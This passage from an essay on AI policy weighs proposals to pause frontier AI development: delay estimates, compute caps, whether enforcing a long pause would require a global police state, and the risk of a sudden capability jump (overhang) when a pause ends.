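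Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it applied throughout the period of fast progress, Lifland would expect delays of about two and four weeks. The company is also postponing pretraining of its next model by six weeks. That would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These estimates are medians of wide ranges.

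Delays of this size would not give followers much time. The best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a two-month delay would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead if followers kept their usual pace. They might slow down, since they would have fewer new models to learn from.

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei wants governments to block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving governments that power but expects the judgements to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. Inspectors can check a compute cap without settling how dangerous a model is. The two-to-three-day estimate is another reason to prefer a cap, because delaying one training run achieves little while the experiments for the next one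 continue.

Of the measures in this debate, a cap on research compute also affects falling costs most directly, because it limits the experiments that Whitfill and his co-authors assume algorithmic progress depends on. Methods that need only small experiments would weaken its effect, as would research done by AI.

Lifland doubts that measures within one country can be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. The treaty's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a deal such as the MIRI draft. If China refused, the project would have the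 United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

### Whether a long pause needs ever stricter enforcement

Matthew Barnett (not to be confused with Peter Barnett) argued in 2023 that falling costs make an indefinite pause itself dangerous. He thought the pause might well hold, but only if governments built an oppressive system to enforce it.

Matthew Barnett uses Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power to suggest that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations. That much compute cost around $1 million in 2023, and it is also the draft treaty's upper limit. Nobody knows how to do this yet, but if somebody found out, they could train human-level AI without exceeding that limit.

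Making chips scarce would only postpone the problem. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the cost of chips elevenfold, ordinary hardware progress would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Algorithmic progress is faster and comes largely from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping it would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech.

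Countries would also have a growing incentive to cheat, because AI could make them very rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, where the gains are much smaller. Matthew Barnett concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he is uncertain about this.

He does not think calling a pause temporary solves the problem. Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a permanent exit. A pause that ends only when developers prove their systems safe might never end, since no such proof exists. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

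The simplest reply from supporters of a pause is that it may need to last only a few years. Most of the surveillance in this argument becomes necessary only after decades of falling costs. In the first years, dangerous training still takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can find without watching everybody. Some supporters add that governments would abandon a pause long before they accepted a police state. That makes tyranny less likely, but these supporters also concede that the pause would eventually end.

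Another reply is that a pause would slow the trends, because fewer researchers with fewer chips would be working on efficiency. At a slower rate of 1.35x a year, the coalition would have nine years before the 16-chip limit fell to a single chip, instead of two and a half. But the slower rate depends partly on the research restrictions that Matthew Barnett finds objectionable. A government can count on that rate less if the pause relies more on voluntary compliance.

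Even a temporary delay can be useful. It would give safety researchers more time with models that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments more time to prepare. The treaty's drafters think five years might reduce the risk substantially, although they want the option of a much longer halt. Matthew Barnett agrees that extra time for safety research is valuable, but expects each further year to add less while the downsides of delay keep growing. He is much less certain that a brief pause would be a mistake than that a long one would be.

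The objection is therefore strong against a pause of several decades with no way to end it, and fairly weak against a pause of three to five years. For a pause of about ten years, its strength depends on how much research slows, which nobody has measured under a real pause.

### When the pause ends

Another objection is that capability may jump when a pause ends. During the pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, but nobody may use them to train a stronger model. Once the pause ends, developers can use this whole stockpile, usually called an overhang, at once.

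Overhang has the same cause as spread, but it concerns how sharply the best models improve once the pause ends, rather than how many people can use an existing capability during it. Overhang would be a danger even if only one company had any chips.

If methods improve 3x a year and chips improve 1.3x a year during a three-year pause, a developer who spends the same amount after the pause as before it gets about 59 times as much effective training. Without the pause, the developer would have gained this efficiency gradually, and safety researchers could have studied several models along the way. Matthew Barnett adds that governments might expect the jump and keep extending the pause to avoid it, which would make the eventual jump larger.

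Some remedies for spread make overhang worse. Under a fixed compute limit, models improve slowly during the pause as developers adopt better methods, which leaves a smaller jump in capability at the end. A limit that falls as methods improve prevents this slow improvement, but the whole gain then becomes available when the pause ends. Restricting research helps with both spread and overhang, because it leaves fewer new methods to use. The draft treaty would also let its council cap the yearly production of AI chips, mainly to stop a country from stockpiling them and then withdrawing. Governments could reduce the jump further by raising the limit in small steps when the pause ended and running tests after each one, but they would need to keep the inspectors and chip registers in place until the last step.
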